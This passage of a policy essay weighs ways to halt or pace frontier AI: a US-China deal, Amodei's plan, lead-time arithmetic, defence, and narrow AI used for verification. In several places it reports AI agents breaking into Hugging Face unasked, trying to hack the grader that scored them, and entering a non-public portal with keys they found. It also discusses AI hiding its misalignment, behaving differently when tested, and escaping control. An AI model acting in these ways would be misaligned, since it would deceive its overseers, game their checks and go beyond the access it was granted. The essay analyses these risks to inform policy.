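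MIRI suggests moving the red lines much earlier, to advanced chip factories and large concentrations of chips. Satellites and inspectors can see those, and an attacker would not have to judge how capable a model was. With that change, MAIM starts to resemble MIRI's treaty backed by a threat of force. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that international verification will eventually supplement spying and sabotage, so the two sides differ mainly about whether threats or an agreement should come first.

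### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The US and China have so far agreed to talk about AI but not to limit its development. Their summit in Washington on 25 September 2026 produced no binding agreement on AI, and Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes the US Trade Representative as confirming "no specific new AI developments". *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (Slashdot, 2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a round of discussions in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI.

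*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the dialogue could cover almost any kind of AI despite its name.

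Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if it works, it would not stop either country from training a more capable model.

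Trump also told the Shenzhen meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Judging by those statements, the United States would be more likely than China to refuse a halt agreement. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But Xi gives up little by calling for cooperation while Trump is refusing it, and nobody has tested whether China would accept inspectors.

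Sceptics can point out that the United States tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and that a few weeks earlier it had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online contrasted that order with calls for cooperation (*What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, 2026). Analysts who spoke to ABC News after the September summit saw a risk that both countries share, but expected competition to hinder cooperation (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

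Supporters of a deal answer that it doesn't depend on goodwill. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs and on which kinds of development to slow or pause when they appear. Wagman, who once ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating risky and expensive enough that complying is the better choice.

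Some of Wagman's warning signs, such as how much AI research AIs do on their own, are as hard to see from outside as Hendrycks's red line. Another is an unusual increase in computing power, which inspectors could measure. It would be easier for the new dialogue to start with computing power, but only if the American government drops its objection to international limits.

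## Could a leading country stay ahead of holdouts instead of stopping them?

If the United States and China never agree on limits, the country with the strongest AI could let holdouts continue and try to stay ahead of them. Its own systems would find weaknesses before attackers did, and by the time a holdout built something dangerous, the rest of the world would have prepared for it. This strategy doesn't require a treaty or inspectors abroad. But the leader has to be far enough ahead to make its own AI safe, and its defences have to work against whatever the holdouts eventually build.

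### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed the best-known version. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were so weak that using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

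Under his plan, each leading company would let independent evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training new models, but more slowly.

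The plan has to deal with holdouts at home as well as abroad. Leicht and Singer point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that one major developer refusing to slow down would leave almost as much risk as before, and that President Trump has shown no interest in making companies comply. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer thinks Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

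According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. He expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. If those projects avoided disaster, he thinks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants to keep export controls, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips.

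In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He sounded less opposed a week later, when Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that he would support a verifiable pause that included China. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* that he doubts such an agreement would last and prefers national rules, chip controls and limits on distillation. Much of his disagreement with advocates of a halt is therefore about whether enforcement can work.

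### How much time can a lead buy?

Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American lead in AI models at six to nine months. If the leader is $L$ months ahead and wants to reach a dangerous level of capability at least $m$ months before its rival, it can afford a delay of at most

$$L - m$$

months. With a three-month margin, that comes to between three and six months. Amodei's extra year or two doesn't fit, so he needs either a longer lead or China's cooperation.

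The AI Futures Project thinks even two years would be too short. In its reply to Part 2, Lifland argues for a slowdown of many years because he thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Kokotajlo explains why in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An AI that knows it is misaligned may hide it until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on testing to reveal every failure. He also expects that developers will have to stop several times, reassess and perhaps start again with a different design. He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough.

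Part 2 does contain a specific speed limit, which would bar a company from using a much more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days after training it. Lifland reports median delays of about two months for full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work. The ranges around these medians are very wide, and the estimates rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delay is modest partly because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

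Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day waiting period. The AI Futures Project estimates that keeping this up for as long as AI research was accelerating would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

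The United States can take these measures and stay ahead because they are small. A two-month delay would use up between a fifth and a third of its lead.

The lead may last longer than this subtraction suggests. Kokotajlo thinks that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they build on American progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also says that most advances in one country soon reach the other. A leader that slows down would then lose less of its lead, as in Gan's model, where a six-month lead lasts twelve months.

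Chips may provide a more durable advantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, while Freedom Frequency puts it at seven. If the same methods are available to both countries and each pools all its chips, the compute needed has to fall ninefold before China can complete a training run that the United States can complete today. That takes

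$$\frac{\ln 9}{\ln r}$$

years, or two years if the requirement falls threefold a year and a little under one at tenfold. Real companies don't pool their chips, and the leading American ones have only about 3.5 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts. Parrack thinks that makes their research about 1.9 times as fast, because adding more experiments and more AI researchers brings diminishing returns.

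The United States' ninefold advantage over China in compute would let it slow its research and still keep pace. If China had 1 unit of compute and put half of it into research, the United States could match that with 0.5 of its 9 units. It would have 8.5 units left for safety, security and everything else, 17 times what China would have left.

Theft could erase much of a leading country's advantage. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or research secrets. Both Parrack and Christiano see a slowdown as a chance for companies to improve their security.

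### Plan B

The AI Futures Project treats staying ahead as a fallback. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or a complete shutdown. He would turn to Plan B only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. Under Plan B, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the government tried to slow China down.

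*Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* summarises Plan B as fighting China, which includes sabotaging its AI projects. Plan C is to "burn the lead", meaning that the leader uses its head start for safety work. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, expects Plan B to give one to three years for safety work and Plan C two to nine months, compared with about ten years under Plan A. Amodei's proposal is closest to Plan C, with export controls to lengthen the lead.

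Plan B therefore tries to stop or at least hinder the main holdout, which brings back the danger of escalation that comes with sabotage. Greenblatt estimates that it would also gain three years at most, less than Lifland thinks necessary. It makes sense as a fallback, since two years of safety work are better than six months, but it is much riskier than a successful agreement would be.

### Where does defence work?

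Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This is most plausible for defense against hacking. A leader with a better model can look for flaws in software before holdouts can, and a flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has installed the fix.

The fix has to reach people in time, however. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines get it every $h$ months, and holdouts can find the same flaw after $L$ months. The share still exposed is then

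$$2^{-L/h}.$$

The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lag the leading models by roughly six months. If half of a program's remaining users update each month, less than 2% are still exposed after six months. If it takes a year for half to update, 71% are still exposed after six months. Browsers update themselves quickly, but hospital scanners and factory controllers may run old software for years.

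Replacing a whole technology takes longer still. In 2016 the American standards agency NIST began looking for encryption that could resist quantum computers, and it published its first standards in 2024. By then the US government had set a target of 2035 for moving its own systems over. AI can speed up the design and testing, but organisations still have to find the old equipment and pay for its replacement.

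Many organisations are not ready for attacks that AI can already carry out. Parrack notes that OpenAI has warned more than 100 of them about misbehaviour by its agents. For instance, the agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia and collected US census data with access keys they found online. Parrack argues that greater American computing power would allow several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. Those defenders would help find and fix flaws, but a hospital with no one to install the fixes would gain little.

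Kokotajlo thinks societies can mostly manage the misuse of AI by weak actors, but makes an exception for biological weapons, where attack may be easier than defence. A virus spreads by itself, and its makers need to succeed only once. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. Researchers had designed vaccines within weeks, but trials and manufacturing took most of the year. A better AI would speed up the design, which was already quick. Stocks of masks and cleaner indoor air would work against many different viruses, but governments have to pay for them before anyone knows which virus is coming.

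MIRI argues that a single technology that nobody can defend against would be enough to defeat the whole strategy. Let $q_i$ be the chance that defences hold against the $i$-th dangerous technology. If the chances are independent, the chance that defences hold against all $n$ of them is

$$q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n.$$

If a leading country has an independent 95% chance of defending against each of ten technologies, its chance of defending against all ten is about 60%. If its chance against just one of them drops to 10%, the overall chance falls to about 6%, and better defences against the other nine could raise it to 10% at most.

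Nuclear weapons are a partial counterexample. No country can reliably stop a large missile attack, yet deterrence has so far prevented one. A leading country might likewise deter another state from using an AI-designed weapon. Deterrence is much weaker against a small group that authorities can't identify or that doesn't care about surviving. It is weaker still against an AI that has escaped its makers' control, because threatening the makers no longer affects what the AI does. MIRI worries most about that last case, where its argument is strongest.

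### Preparing for AI that others will have

The idea of adapting to dangerous AI predates the current debate about pacing. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues argued that controlling who has a capability becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, so societies should also reduce the harm it does once it has spread. They can make harmful use less likely (for example, by prosecuting it), block its immediate effects (for example, with better network security), and limit the damage afterwards (for example, by restoring files from backups).

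Bernardi and colleagues presented adaptation as a complement to limits on development. Later proposals also combine the two. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, on the blog Noahpinion, pairs technologies that help society withstand and recover from AI-driven disruption with measures to lengthen the American lead over China. It also supports verification tools that could allow rivals who distrust each other to make an agreement.

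Adaptation is worth funding whatever governments decide about a halt, because some dangerous models may spread under any treaty and existing open-weight models can't be recalled. But if capabilities spread within four to ten months, there is little time to adapt, and damage can be repaired afterwards only if somebody is still able to do it. One example from Bernardi and colleagues is a loss of control in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI. Institutions could notice that and take some decisions back, but they might not be able to after a sudden takeover by a superintelligence.

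### The leader has to keep moving

Suppose American companies stop just below the level at which an AI could escape control, and Chinese companies reach the same point six to nine months later and continue. To stay ahead, the United States would have to cross that level first. It would then be building the kind of system that a halt is meant to prevent, by a deadline that depends on its rivals' progress.

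Amodei's commitment to stop runs into this problem. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But its decision would not stop developers in China, and he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. If safe AI did turn out to be impossible for now, somebody would have to make the other developers stop too, and the United States would need the enforcement that this strategy was meant to avoid.

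A lead also doesn't make the follower's system safer. If Amodei is right that Chinese projects will run serious alignment risks, they will run the same risks a few months after the Americans. The lead helps only if American AI can by then contain a Chinese system that has escaped control. Containing a superintelligence would almost certainly take superhuman capability, so tolerating holdouts can lead to the same requirement as Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act.

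The leader's progress may also make its rivals hurry. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead a "race to the top" on safety, and so draws other companies into both races. In Part 2, the essay Mowshowitz is criticising, Amodei describes the race to the top as showing by example that responsible practices are possible. He says it works to some extent even for a company that isn't in front, and acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field. Rival states could react violently. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Critch made a similar prediction about rival laboratories.

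Staying ahead works better against weak holdouts. A group with 16 chips is years behind the leading companies, and a shortage of chips keeps it there unless somebody publishes a dangerous model. A lead also makes a secret project a less useful way to gain power. A government that hid 100,000 chips would gain little if other countries were openly running hundreds of millions, but it might dominate if they had dismantled theirs. Even with a lead in place, a holdout could still lose control of what it builds.

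### Could narrow superhuman AI be enough?

The leader could avoid this problem if AI could be superhuman at the tasks that help with enforcement without being superhuman at everything. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this in mathematics, where he was comfortable with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis. AI later helped prove it, in November 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reports that it had a version of that proof in Lean the next day.

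Lean is a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof against fixed rules, so a dishonest AI could not get a false theorem past a sound checker by being persuasive. Mathematicians still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to trust the AI that found the proof or understand how it found it.

Nobody can check an enforcement plan the way mathematicians check a proof. "Every holdout stops, and nothing else goes badly wrong" is not a formal statement, and people would disagree about what to include in one. Instead of fixed axioms, the plan relies on uncertain facts about hidden sites and has to work against opponents who will react to it. Mathematicians can also check a proof as often as they like before using it, but a plan to disable every unauthorised chip on earth would get its first full test when someone carried it out. If the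 AI that wrote the plan had a hidden purpose, the flaw might be in a part that officials never thought to question.

Smaller tasks are easier to check. Inspectors can visit any secret data centre that an AI reports, but if it reports none, they can't easily tell whether any exist. They could test the AI on sites they already know about. If it found all of 60 such sites, chosen at random, they could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in twenty similar sites. The test would not help if the real secret sites were better hidden, or if the AI recognised the test and behaved differently outside it.

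Programmers can use machine-checked proofs to show that the software in a monitoring device does what its specification requires, and AI makes such proofs much easier to produce. But a proof covers only what the specification mentions, so it would not reveal that the device leaked secrets through its radio emissions unless the specification included those emissions.

General-purpose systems can also produce checkable results. In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao described a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, as extremely quick to verify. Someone had found it with Fable, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. A government that used such a model only for mathematics would still have a system that could do many other things, which matters because a check protects people only if the AI can't tamper with it. Amodei notes that in the Hugging Face attack,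 OpenAI's agents tried to hack into the grader that scored their results on an evaluation.

Truly narrow systems, like AlphaFold, avoid most of this danger, and both MIRI's treaty and Hendrycks's proposed pause would allow them. Such systems could make inspectors and defenders considerably more effective without requiring the leader to build a general superhuman AI. They probably couldn't contain a superintelligence once a holdout had built one, so they would have to be used while chip controls and research limits still kept holdouts from building one. Verification is a good place to start. Singer describes the science of verification as still young, and engineers can attack a new monitoring device in a laboratory for as long as they like before any government relies on it.
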